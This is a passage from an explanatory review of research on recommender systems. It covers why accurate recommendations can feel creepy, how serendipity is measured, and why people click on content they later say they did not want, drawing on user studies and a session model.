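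The advertisers matched each product to the web page without predicting anything about an individual, so every visitor to the page had the same chance of seeing the advertisement. Viewers may have thought somebody was tracking them, but they could equally have felt that a pushy seller was trying to manipulate them, a possibility Goldfarb and Tucker also consider. The medicine figures are still a useful check on the health scores in Torkamaan and colleagues' study. People apparently don't mind relevant advertisements about sensitive matters if the advertisements are discreet.

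### Why an explanation can soothe or alarm

A company can sometimes stop a recommendation from feeling creepy by explaining why it appeared, as happened in the students' e-mails. But Torkamaan and colleagues cite a study of online advertising by Eslami and others in which both vague and very specific explanations could feel creepy. A vague explanation leaves people guessing, while a specific one may show them for the first time how closely somebody has been following them.

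Suppose the video app had put a line of text under Marit's recommendation. "Picked for you" would have given her no information. "Because you gave five stars to three videos about separation" would have reminded her of something she did on purpose, and she might not have minded. "Because you paused over a similar video for eleven seconds last night" would have been the clearest explanation but very likely the worst, because it would have removed the ambiguity and given her a good reason to object to the data.

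Langer and König's third study, with 153 people, provides some evidence that clarity is more closely linked to puzzlement than to unease. Viewers who found the situation in the video clearer scored lower on creepy ambiguity (a correlation of −0.34), but hardly lower on emotional creepiness (−0.14, which could be chance). Viewers who thought they could have controlled the situation scored lower on both, by about the same amount. An explanation might therefore reduce people's puzzlement but not their unease, whereas a way to stop the calls might reduce both.

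These correlations are weak evidence, however. Everyone saw the same video, so the study compares people who judged it differently, and being calm might make a person find the situation clearer, more controllable and less creepy. The link between clarity and ambiguity is also nearly true by definition, because one set of questions covers whether it was clear what was happening and the other covers whether things happened that the person did not understand.

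When people learn that their data is being collected probably matters too. According to Aguirre and colleagues, people who know beforehand have in a sense agreed to it by carrying on, while people who discover it from an ad find out too late to refuse. A disclosure that would reassure someone before collection could therefore alarm them if they first saw it beside an ad. Companies have reasons not to ask permission every time. Aguirre and colleagues cite an industry estimate that asking each time would make online tasks take 2.5 times as long.

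It may also matter whether the explanation tells people anything they need to know. Chief Marketer retells a story, which it suspects is a myth, about a travel company whose mailing flopped and drew complaints after it included the phrase "because you travel to Germany". The recipients already knew they traveled to Germany, so if the offer was obviously for such people, the phrase only reminded them that the company kept track of their trips.

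### Being watched while making up one's mind

People can object to a company watching them even before the company has recommended anything. *Don't Look at Me* (Zwebner and Schrift, 2020) summarises research on people who know they are being observed as they shop or choose. They particularly disliked being observed while they were still working out what they wanted. They felt that it threatened their autonomy, and they changed their behaviour to avoid being observed.

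Some people object to being recorded while they are still making up their minds. They have no settled preference yet for the system to forecast correctly, so their objection is closer to one about data collection, except that it depends on when the company collects the data. A user might not mind an app recording that she subscribed to a tennis channel, since she had already decided by then. She might mind a great deal if it recorded her opening and closing three videos about separation on a night when she didn't know whether she wanted to leave her partner. Recommenders depend on records like this because hesitation is informative. But if people browse differently because they feel watched, the records become a worse guide to what they like.

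### Does the feeling wear off?

Langer and König think that emotional creepiness could decline as a situation becomes familiar, as some other negative feelings do. They offer this as a conjecture. Their four studies measured each person only once, so they can't show whether customers get used to a company knowing them well.

Woźniak and colleagues asked 20 people to rate the same device, a small robot called HEXBUG, twice, at least two weeks apart. The ratings agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.82 out of 1. This shows that the questionnaire gives steady results, but we can learn little from it about habituation, because the participants didn't live with the robot in between. One member of their discussion groups recalled finding Amazon's voice assistant Alexa "super creepy" when it first came out, and still found it scary after years of hearing about it. Using Alexa might have helped,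 but that person had refused to buy one.

To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months as they receive the same kind of recommendation, and ask about more than creepiness. A falling creepiness score would be good news for users if they had learned where the recommendations came from and decided they were harmless. But the score could also fall because users had given up expecting privacy, or because the most uncomfortable ones had left and stopped answering the survey.

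### How much of the discomfort is due to accuracy?

To show that accuracy itself feels creepy, an experiment would have to vary the accuracy of recommendations while keeping people's knowledge of the source and their level of control the same. Torkamaan and colleagues instead compared an exact match with other kinds of situations, and didn't include a poor guess by the same system.

Rook, Sabic and Zanker (2020), in *Engagement in proactive recommendations*, varied the accuracy of recommendations. They had 127 business students plan an imaginary trip to London for a royal wedding, using an app on their own phones. After a minute, the app began sending half the students links that helped with finding transport and a hotel, and the other half generic links about London. The students noticed the difference in quality, but on average those with the better links didn't click significantly more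 or spend significantly longer on the task. Students who worried more about privacy did both, which is the opposite of what one might expect if accurate help scared them away.

The experiment is weak evidence about creepiness, though, because it didn't measure it. Everyone in a group received the same links, so "accurate" meant useful for the task, and the app didn't predict anything about individual students. The time measure is also questionable. The average was more than eleven hours, presumably because some students started the task and came back to it much later. Rook and colleagues report that privacy-minded students spent longer, especially when the links were accurate, but the published coefficient has the opposite sign under the coding they describe.

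The best evidence that accuracy plays some part is therefore still the 3.35 for an exact match about health. People may treat a correct guess as a clue to what the company knows about them. Anyone might recommend a popular film, but a company that recommends the right treatment must have learned about the illness somehow, and a more precise guess implies that it knows more. If so, accuracy contributes to the creepiness by revealing how much the company knows, and the same guess should be much less creepy if it came from a form the patient had filled in the day before. Torkamaan and colleagues similarly write that highly accurate recommendations may feel creepy when people can't see how the system arrived at them. No experiment described here shows that accuracy feels creepy to people who know the source, accept it and can switch the recommendations off.

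Some of those people might still object to being so predictable, and a creepiness questionnaire could easily miss that objection. If Marit knew exactly how the app worked and found nothing improper in it, the situation would not be ambiguous to her. She would score low on the ambiguity half of Langer and König's scale, and if McAndrew and Koehnke are right, "creepy" would be the wrong word for what she feels.

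## Do people want surprises more than accurate recommendations?

People may find an app dull even if they trust it completely. If Marit's home page showed her only tennis and cello lessons, she could complain that the app knows her too well without finding it creepy. Researchers have studied this kind of complaint for about twenty years, and many of them want recommenders to surprise people as well as suit their tastes. In user studies, the surprises people enjoyed were mostly well chosen, so the studies give little support to the idea that people dislike accurate prediction.

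### How to count surprises

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach, 2010) uses the example of an action film fan to distinguish novelty, diversity and serendipity, which people often confuse. An action film he has never heard of is a novel recommendation, though he might have found it himself. Adding a comedy because other action fans like comedies makes the list more diverse. A documentary he would never have expected is serendipitous if he watches it and finds it interesting.

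To count such cases, researchers have to decide what would have been obvious. Ge and colleagues compare the system with a very simple recommender, for example one that picks popular items from a person's favourite categories. Anything that the real system recommends and the simple one doesn't counts as unexpected. In the version given by Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin, in *On Unexpectedness in Recommender Systems*, the score is

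serendipity = (number of recommended items that are both unexpected and useful) / (number of recommended items)

Suppose the app recommends ten videos to Marit. The simple recommender would have picked six of them, all about tennis or the cello. The other four are an old film, a chess final, a documentary about a violin maker and a car review. She likes the first three but not the car review, so the list's serendipity score is 3/10, or 0.3. If she also likes five of the six obvious videos, she likes eight out of ten. If the app then swaps the six obvious videos for random ones and she likes none of them, the serendipity score is still 0.3, although the list is much worse.

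The original formula from Ge and colleagues divides by the number of unexpected items instead of the length of the list, so it measures how often the system's surprises succeed rather than how much of the list consists of successful surprises. It gives Marit's first list 3/4, or 0.75, and would give a perfect 1 to a list of nine obvious videos and one welcome surprise.

Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin also object that a simple recommender's list may have little to do with what a particular person expects. They prefer to start from the items the person does expect, such as films they have seen and similar ones, and to measure how far a new item lies from these. Each person has a preferred distance. Anything much closer is obvious, and anything much further away seems irrelevant. One form of their model is

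usefulness = q·r − λ(δ − δ*)²

where r is the rating the person would give the item, δ is its distance from what they expect, and δ* is their preferred distance. The constants q and λ stand for how much the person cares about quality and about getting the right amount of surprise. Let q and λ both be 1 and δ* be 2. A film that Marit would rate 5 but fully expects (δ = 0) is then worth 5 − 4 = 1. A film she would rate 4 at her preferred distance is worth 4, and an equally good film at a distance of 5 is worth 4 − 9 = −5. On this model people will give up some quality for a surprise, but only for a surprise of about the right size.

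People describe good surprises in more varied ways than either formula covers. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) presents a questionnaire developed through 27 interviews with people who had just been browsing Instagram, YouTube, Spotify and similar services. It defines serendipity as a lucky encounter with something both refreshing and enriching. A video about a nearby bar can count if the viewer needed an idea for a date. Something half-forgotten from childhood can also count, so Marit's old film could qualify even if it isn't new to her. One man had trouble with a question about whether he had found only what he expected. He said that if he spends enough time on Spotify, he expects to find things he didn't know.

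### Variety and unfamiliar films

An early study by Ziegler and colleagues (2005) measured how similar the items in a recommendation list were to one another. According to Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Ziegler's team found that covering more topics in a list made people more satisfied with it. That could happen even if nobody wanted a surprise, because a more varied list is more likely to include something a person likes.

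In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues (2014) asked people to compare lists of films from three common algorithms. People were more satisfied with lists they found diverse and less satisfied with lists they found novel, and their satisfaction predicted which algorithm they finally chose. Negative wording is unlikely to explain the result for novelty, because the questions asked which list had more pleasantly surprising films as well as which had more unexpected ones. The researchers add, in a passage quoted in Caulfield's *The Recommender's Paradox* (2016), that novelty did the most harm to first impressions, even though they had limited how obscure the films could be. Perhaps new users look for films they know to judge whether the system understands their taste.

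In 2018 Kotkov and colleagues surveyed 475 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender, and tested eight definitions of serendipity. They asked, for instance, whether people had first heard of a film through MovieLens, whether it differed from what they usually watched, and whether they had expected to enjoy it. Users said that films that met most of the definitions had broadened their tastes, but none of the definitions was linked to greater satisfaction.

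### The bestseller that surprised everyone

*How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2,348 responses from a much larger survey on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. Each person was shown one product, picked by one of four randomly assigned algorithms, and asked for their reactions. The simplest algorithm recommended the most-clicked product to everybody. The other three used collaborative filtering, adjusted to favour relevance, novelty or serendipity. The serendipity version took account of the order in which people had clicked on things, and so of what they tended to look at next.

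The researchers ranked all the answers together, and the table shows each group's average rank. A higher number means stronger agreement, and a typical group would score about 1,174.

| Algorithm | Unexpected | Relevant | Timely | Pleasant surprise | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestseller | 1,301 | 1,048 | 1,003 | 1,062 | 1,013 |
| Relevance | 1,178 | 1,169 | 1,111 | 1,143 | 1,155 |
| Novelty | 1,102 | 1,130 | 1,182 | 1,183 | 1,184 |
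| Serendipity | 1,122 | 1,346 | 1,396 | 1,306 | 1,340 |

People found the bestseller recommendations the most surprising and the least satisfying. The serendipity algorithm's recommendations were not very surprising, despite its name, but people found them by far the most relevant and best timed. People seem to have liked them because the algorithm predicted better.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how the answers depended on one another. When a product seemed one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) more unexpected, people's agreement that it was a pleasant surprise rose by 0.23 standard deviations. A one standard deviation rise in pleasant surprise went with a 0.31 rise in satisfaction. In the model, unexpectedness affects satisfaction only through pleasant surprise, so its total effect is the product of these two numbers, about 0.07. The total effects of relevance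 and timeliness, summed over all routes in the model, are about 0.35 and 0.40, roughly five times as large.

The researchers call these links causal, but everybody answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who liked the product may simply have agreed with every favourable statement about it. "A pleasant surprise" is also a favourable verdict in itself, which could be why this survey linked serendipity to satisfaction when Kotkov's did not. More curious people were significantly happier with the serendipity algorithm than with the relevance or novelty versions. Less curious people showed the same tendency, but the difference could be due to chance. These results are one reason to fit the amount of novelty to the person.

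The survey continued until March 2018. *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used the answers of 11,429 people to test 22 formulas that score surprise by how unlike a person's past clicks a product was, or how unpopular it was in general. The best formula had a correlation of only 0.13 with how unexpected people found the product, and hardly any correlated with whether it was a pleasant surprise. Multiplying the five most successful formulas by relevance raised their correlations with pleasant surprise to between 0.50 and 0.62. The correlations reached about 0.7 when timeliness was included too.

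This improvement is less impressive than it looks because much of it comes from comparing people's opinions on relevance and timeliness with their other opinions, which a company wouldn't have before making a recommendation. The result still suggests that distance from someone's past behaviour is a poor guide to what will delight them.

### Six weeks of broader recommendations

To see what people do over several weeks, rather than how they react to one product, Sun and colleagues ran a field experiment on MovieLens. They first interviewed 17 of its active users and asked whether the site had pigeonholed them by recommending films too much like those they already knew. Of the 16 who answered, 12 felt that it had. But of the ten who said how they felt about this, six were neutral and only one called it a bad experience. Some found narrow recommendations useful when they wanted to choose quickly.

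The experiment ran with 1,859 users from early November to mid-December 2022. The researchers split users into two halves, those with more varied tastes and those with less varied tastes, based on the films they had rated. Within each half, some users kept the old home page. Others got an extra row of broad recommendations, drawn from all 24 groups into which the researchers had sorted the films. The rest got a similar row and a slider for adjusting how broad the recommendations were.

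Among people with varied tastes, those with the plain extra row rated 13.4 films on average during the trial, compared with 9.2 for those with the old page. Yet in the three months afterwards, they added 0.52 films to their wishlists per login, compared with 0.88. Their average rating was also lower, at 2.71 compared with 2.94, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people with narrower tastes, those who had the slider logged in more often than those with the old page, and their wishlist additions and ratings did not fall significantly.

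More activity therefore did not reliably mean more satisfaction. The lower ratings are hard to interpret because they came after the researchers had removed the extra row. People who had got used to rating more films may also have started including ones they cared less about. With eight measures, several groups and two periods to compare, a few differences would probably look significant by chance. One user disliked the row simply because even its top films had predicted ratings below 3, and this person wanted to skip them.

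### Shopping for a camera

Whether people welcome variety also depends on what they are looking for. *The Impact of Types of Recommendation System on User Satisfaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which 184 students in South Korea imagined buying a camera. Some had already chosen a Sony model from a series made for video blogging. Others only knew they wanted a camera for a trip. Each student then saw one of two pages with eight products. One page had seven Sony cameras, six of them from that series, and the other mixed brands and included disposable cameras, lenses and camera rentals.

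Students who knew what they wanted were about 0.7 points more satisfied with the Sony page than with the mixed one, on a scale where the average score was about 5. Students who were still looking around were about 0.5 points less satisfied with the Sony page and reported more reactance to it. The researchers conclude that accurate recommendations put off shoppers who are still looking around.

But "accurate" in this experiment meant similar to one kind of Sony camera. For someone who had mentioned only a trip, a page full of cameras for video bloggers was a poor guess. Suppose a shop's staff estimate a 50% chance that a traveller wants a small digital camera, a 30% chance that she wants a disposable one and a 20% chance that she would rather rent. A page with eight small digital cameras will suit her half the time, whereas a page with some of each will always include something suitable. The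 mixed page is better because it reflects a realistic estimate of what she might want, so liking it wouldn't show that she objects to accuracy.

### Scoring surprise from records

Asking users is slow, so researchers also try to recognise good surprises in records of past behaviour. *SPADE* (Vente, Peirsman and colleagues, 2026) scores every item for a given user on its popularity and its similarity to what the user has chosen before. The items that no other item beats on both counts form a boundary of obvious choices. A recommendation earns more the further it lies from that boundary, but only if the item appears in a part of the user's record that the researchers held back. In tests on five datasets, the measure prevented algorithms from earning high scores with irrelevant or impersonal lists. The records can't show whether the user felt surprised or was glad afterwards.

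*Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) collects measures for recommenders built on generative models. One divides each surprise's value by log₂(i + 1), where i is its position in the list, so surprises nearer the top count for more. If Marit's three welcome surprises came first, third and seventh in her list of ten, they would score 1 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 1.83. In the last three places, they would score 0.91. Another measure counts items that rank low on the user's interest but high on their satisfaction, which is close to what most people mean by a happy discovery.

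The first of these measures requires someone to decide which items count as surprises. Binst and Smets suggest using their questionnaire to check such scores against people's experience, and to check language models that judge serendipity on users' behalf. They think earlier studies often reached the same conclusion about different things, because each used its own questions and many measured only novelty.

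### A good surprise is a correct prediction

Suppose Marit has never watched anything like a documentary about a violin maker. From her history, a video app estimates a 2% chance that she would click on one and a 30% chance that she would click on a tennis video. It also predicts that she would give the documentary 4.8 stars and the tennis video 3.5. The app recommends the documentary, and she watches it and gives it five stars. The recommendation surprises her, but it is also accurate, because the app chose it by predicting how much she would like it rather than what she was most likely to click on.

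Recommendations can be accurate but add little. Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin give the example of a shopping site that recommends milk and bread, which is often right about what customers will buy, but they would have bought them anyway. A more useful system would predict what a recommendation could add. People who complain about obvious suggestions are therefore objecting to what the system predicts and asking for a harder prediction, as Marit does when she wishes the app would forecast what she will be glad to have watched.

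If every recommendation that pleases someone counts as a correct prediction, no experiment could show that people dislike accuracy. A random video might also please Marit without anyone having predicted it, so one welcome surprise may be luck. But a system that produces welcome surprises more often than random choice would must be using information about her, and it needs more of that information to do so more reliably.

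A small music study summarised by Chen and colleagues seems to count against this view. Its 21 participants compared a system designed for serendipity with one designed for accuracy. Most preferred the serendipity system overall, yet they gave its recommendations lower ratings. They may have accepted worse songs for the sake of surprise, as the model with a preferred distance would predict. Or they may have cared more about the best songs than about the average. Five songs all rated 4 have a higher average than five rated 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2, but a listener looking for a new favourite might choose the second list. In either case, a system could learn what these listeners wanted and predict their preferences more accurately.

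### Boredom and changing taste

Much the same is true of boredom. Marit, a hypothetical viewer, might get 8 points of enjoyment from her first tennis video of the evening and 1.5 points less from each one after that. She would get 6 points from a chess video. The second tennis video is worth 6.5 points and the third only 5, so after two she would rather watch chess. An app that scores each video as if it were her first of the evening will keep recommending tennis. It is wrong about the third video, even if she watches it because she is too tired to look for anything else.

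Timing can go wrong over months as well. Someone who likes cameras doesn't necessarily want another one the week after buying one, so Chen and colleagues asked Taobao users whether recommendations were timely. Long use of an app may also make its recommendations less enjoyable, but apparently not by much. Among the 11,429 people in the larger sample, those with thousands of past clicks found products only slightly less surprising and less novel than those with a few hundred. Sun and colleagues also cite evidence that people's viewing narrows over time even without recommendations, so if Marit has stopped watching chess, the app isn't necessarily the cause.

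But better forecasts of boredom would not satisfy everyone. Marit might enjoy tennis every evening and still wish she were the sort of person who watched other things too. An app that perfectly followed her current enjoyment would not help her with this second-order preference. Kotkov's results are encouraging here, since people said that serendipitous films had broadened their tastes even though the films didn't satisfy them more.

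### A random choice that is just as good

An experiment to test whether people want real unpredictability would have to offer them a random pick that is as good as a chosen one. This is difficult with a huge catalogue, where a random video is usually worse. Researchers could instead use a small collection of short films that nearly everybody enjoys. One button would play a random film, and the other would play one chosen based on the person's viewing history. If people still preferred the random button after learning that both led to equally good films, they would seem to value the absence of prediction.

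Even then, some might choose the lottery to protect their privacy, so the system should hold the same data about them whichever button they press. Others might enjoy the gamble for only an evening or two, which is a reason to repeat the choice over several weeks. The researchers could also gradually make the lottery worse. If its films averaged 4.0 stars and the system's picks averaged 4.3, someone who still chose the lottery would be giving up 0.3 stars to avoid being predicted.

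None of the studies described here tested whether people want surprises more than accurate recommendations, though a few come near it. In an experiment with 40 people that Chen and colleagues describe, participants found randomly recommended films less relevant and less serendipitous than films from an algorithm designed to surprise them. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) reports that when MovieLens let its users switch algorithms, they chose two personalized ones much more often than one that ignored their tastes. The impersonal recommendations were probably worse in both cases, so people had a good reason to avoid them however they felt about being predicted. The experiments on defiance suggest that a few people might choose impersonal recommendations if they were just as good.

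## Why do people click on things they say they do not want?

Most people who ask for surprises seem to want better recommendations. People also complain about videos and posts that they choose night after night but say they don't want. The app correctly predicts that Marit will watch divorce videos after midnight, but at breakfast she says she would rather have watched a cello lesson and gone to bed.

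A recommender that learns only from clicks counts a correctly predicted click as a success, because it doesn't record what the user thinks of that click the next morning. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) lists possible reasons for a twelve-second stop at a video. The viewer may enjoy such videos and want more, find this one eye-catching but a waste of time, or be watching something they hate. They may also not have been watching at all, because their spouse had started talking to them. The system records the same twelve seconds in every case, so a forecast of a twelve-second stop would be correct whatever the reason.

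### Two clips and two kinds of accuracy

Suppose that on each of 100 evenings the app offers Marit two clips, one about a divorce and one a cello lesson. She clicks on the divorce clip 70 times and the cello lesson 30 times. Each morning a researcher asks which she would rather have watched, and she names the divorce clip 20 times and the cello lesson 80 times. She never regrets a cello lesson, so on the 20 mornings when she names the divorce clip, she had watched it the night before.

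| Forecast for each evening | Matches her click | Matches her answer next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Always the divorce clip | 70% | 20% |
| Always the cello lesson | 30% | 80% |
| A perfect forecast of her click | 100% | 50% |

"Always the divorce clip" is a fairly good forecast of Marit's clicks but a bad forecast of her morning answers, and the reverse is true of "always the cello lesson." Even if the company predicted every click correctly, its forecasts would match her own judgment on only half the evenings, because on the other 50 her click doesn't match her judgment.

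Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one model to predict what people "actually" want to read and another to predict what they "ideally" want to read. The training ratings came from 898 people, who reacted to 52 posts of news articles and rated how much they actually and ideally wanted to read each one. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the posts and then received one recommended article, picked by the actual model, by the ideal model, or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For instance, the ideal model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to pick a paternity scandal.

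When the actual model recommended the article, 52% of people chose to read it, compared with 40% for the ideal model. People also enjoyed the actual model's recommendations more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But those who got the ideal model's recommendation felt better off after reading (3.91 against 3.20) and felt more strongly that their time was well spent (4.26 against 3.87). Everyone had to read the recommended article whatever they chose, so the differences in ratings don't come from comparing only the people who wanted to read it.

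Each model did better by its own standard, much as in Marit's case. The tempting articles still had some value, because a person who enjoys reading about a paternity scandal gets something out of it, even if they don't think it did them any good.

### How a longer session can leave someone worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically how such choices add up over a session. It begins with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who looks only at how fast the chips disappear can't tell which, and may make matters worse by refilling the bowl.

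In the model, a user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, which stand for two ways in which the same person makes decisions. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After that, any video may hook the user, who then goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective self gets a say only after a video that doesn't hook them. Four quantities describe the session:

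- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self, while that self is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

At first the user wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each is worth v − W more to them than doing something else. Then they have had enough. If the last video didn't hook them, they can leave at once. Otherwise they keep watching until one fails to hook them, which takes p/(1 − p) further videos on average. These extra videos give the reflective self nothing, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the two parts together gives

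average length of session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A larger p/(1 − p) makes the session longer and reduces its benefit to the person. A change that only makes it harder to stop watching therefore lengthens the session and leaves the person worse off. Suppose W is 1, v is 2, and the company changes its videos in different ways.

| Change to the videos | q | p | Average length | Net benefit |
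|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 5 videos | 5 |
| They stay interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 videos | 8 |
| They are harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 videos | 2 |
| They are harder still to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 videos | 0 |

Sessions grow from five videos to eight whether the videos become more interesting or just harder to stop watching, so the company can't tell from session length alone which change occurred. With p at 0.9, a session would last 14 videos and leave the user 4 units worse off than staying away. In the model, the user foresees this and doesn't open the app. The company would see one of its most devoted users quit overnight, or go "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it.

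Moreish videos may also be better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8. The net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p increases from 0 to 0.5, but falls after that, reaching zero at about 0.9. Sessions keep getting longer as p increases, so a company that aims for the longest sessions ends up with p well above 0.5. The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it mistakenly treats time spent as a measure of happiness, as a charity also could.

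The model probably understates the harm apps do, because it assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open them. Under that assumption, nobody keeps using an app that makes them worse off on average, but many people open apps out of habit. The model also understates the benefits of apps, since it gives no value to anything a person watches after their reflective self has had enough, even though the readers in Khambatta and colleagues' study enjoyed the tempting articles. It also assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones, but whether those wishes should take priority is a moral question.

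There is decent evidence that people lack self-control with their phones. Brown summarises an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set screen-time limits that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid, 78% of participants set limits that constrained their use and still had them in place in the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Setting such a limit means giving up some freedom, so it is stronger evidence of a self-control problem than a complaint is. But the limits applied to time, so they don't show which videos or posts people would rather have skipped.

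What people click on also depends on what the feed offers. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that steers a social media feed according to wishes people express as they use it. With the tool, videos of the kinds people had asked to see more of made up 49% of what they saw and 59% of their watch time, compared with 20% and 21% in an ordinary feed. People watched the videos they had asked for when the feed offered them, so weakness of will is not the whole problem. The tool did not significantly change how much people saw or watched of the videos they wanted to avoid, such as violent or AI-generated ones, so it may be easier to add what people want than to remove what they don't.

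### Posts that provoke a reaction

Social media companies also count replies and reposts, and people can react to a post for reasons that have little to do with wanting more like it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

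Overall, Twitter users rated the algorithm's tweets higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Both differences are small. The algorithm's selections also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed, so the feed that people used more also showed them political tweets they said they wanted less.

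The overall result doesn't suggest that what people click on generally conflicts with what they want. But a list of the latest tweets involves no prediction at all, so 0.06 is a rather small gain from so much prediction.

Milli and colleagues then picked, from each person's roughly twenty tweets, the ten that the person had said they most wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before, so what people ask for on reflection isn't always more high-minded than what they react to.

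*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why political posts may do badly. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition or care for others, and the researchers compared these with the values users said they held. Posts from the accounts people followed broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well (−0.15).

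In a study by Epstein and colleagues, people's likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies hardly did, with a correlation of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to argue, the algorithm may show them more posts to argue with. The evidence for this is thin, because the study had only 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those reactions were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs direct testing.

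A person who replies "this is wrong" may be in control of themselves and glad they replied. They may object only to the company treating the reply as a request for more.

### Saying what one ought to want

People may also want what they click on but say otherwise when asked. Psychologists use the term social desirability bias for the tendency to give answers that make one look good, such as telling a researcher that one wants more science reporting when one would rather read gossip.

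Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid this in a study of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they naturally would. Four posts came from reliable or educational sources, and four came from an unreliable outlet, a conspiracy site and two fiercely partisan pages. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers didn't label any posts as low-quality. Participants reacted to the reliable or educational posts no more than to the others, but gave them significantly more coins.

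The final group of 20 people can't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers left out anyone who didn't have one. The procedure itself may produce the gap, which all but 4 of the 38 otherwise eligible people showed. Participants had to react to the feed quickly and by instinct, but were encouraged to stop and think when they allocated their coins. They could also react to as many posts as they liked, but had only a limited number of coins. Someone who mildly liked everything could therefore react to all eight posts and still spend most of the coins on two favourites.

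Participants mostly attributed the gap to platforms. They said that provocative posts get more reactions, that companies earn money from attention, and that the most opinionated users react so often that they shape what everyone sees. One described the algorithm as "generating rage and controversy". These are sensible explanations of why a real feed contains such posts, but they don't explain why participants reacted to the bad posts in the mock feed, whose eight posts the researchers had chosen. Participants may have found it more comfortable to blame a platform than to admit they were curious about a conspiracy theory.

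In interviews, the same people arranged 15 posts for an invented user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Kim and colleagues hoped that participants would speak more freely about someone else. The resulting feeds resembled a ranking by popularity even less than random selections did. But people choosing for someone else may pick what they think is good for that person, even if they would choose differently for themselves.

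Wanting to look good can affect what people do as well as what they say. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) examines what happened when X hid who had liked a post from other users. Comparing groups of people, the researchers found no significant effect on stated willingness to like posts that could harm their reputation. Comparing each person's answers for public and private likes, they found that people were more willing to like such posts privately, particularly if they had heard about the change in the news or on X. Participants were rating what they thought they would do, so the study doesn't establish how many real likes are for show. Private clicks, such as Marit's after midnight, should be less affected by the wish to look good.

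Social desirability could also explain part of Khambatta and colleagues' result. The word "ideally" encourages people to give a worthy answer, and someone who believes that finance tips are good for them may say they feel better off after reading some because that also seems like the worthy answer. Participants also said they would pay more for the ideal recommendations, but none had to pay.

### Changing moods and broad questions

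Someone may sincerely want cello lessons at breakfast and divorce stories at midnight, but a survey taken once will record only one of these wishes. *Tasteply* (2026) describes a tool that separates people's lasting preferences from those that depend on the situation. People who tried it recognised a problem with ordinary feeds, where a passing interest can change all their other recommendations. One participant wanted posts about a niche interest to appear only occasionally among lighter ones. A yes-or-no question about that interest would not have fully captured this preference.

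Broad questions can also create a gap by themselves, as an October 2026 study of a news app illustrates. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of records from 698 readers who had a profile of interests and had clicked on at least one article. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. Yet the average overlap between stated and clicked categories was only 0.23, where

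overlap = (number of categories in both lists) / (number of categories in either list)

The list of clicked categories contains up to three categories, the ones the reader clicked on most. Suppose a reader ticked politics, business, sport and science, but clicks mostly on politics, then on crime and weather. They did tick the category they click on most, but it is the only one of the six categories that appears in both lists, so the overlap is 1/6, or 0.17.

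A low score can overstate the mismatch between what readers say they want and what they click on. A reader who ticked six interests would score only 0.5 even if their three most-clicked categories were all among them. Someone who ticked five and clicked on a single article can't score above 0.2. Many of the lowest scores came from people who had hardly used the app. The third of readers with the lowest overlap had a median of two clicks. Among the 175 readers with at least ten clicks, the average overlap was 0.31.

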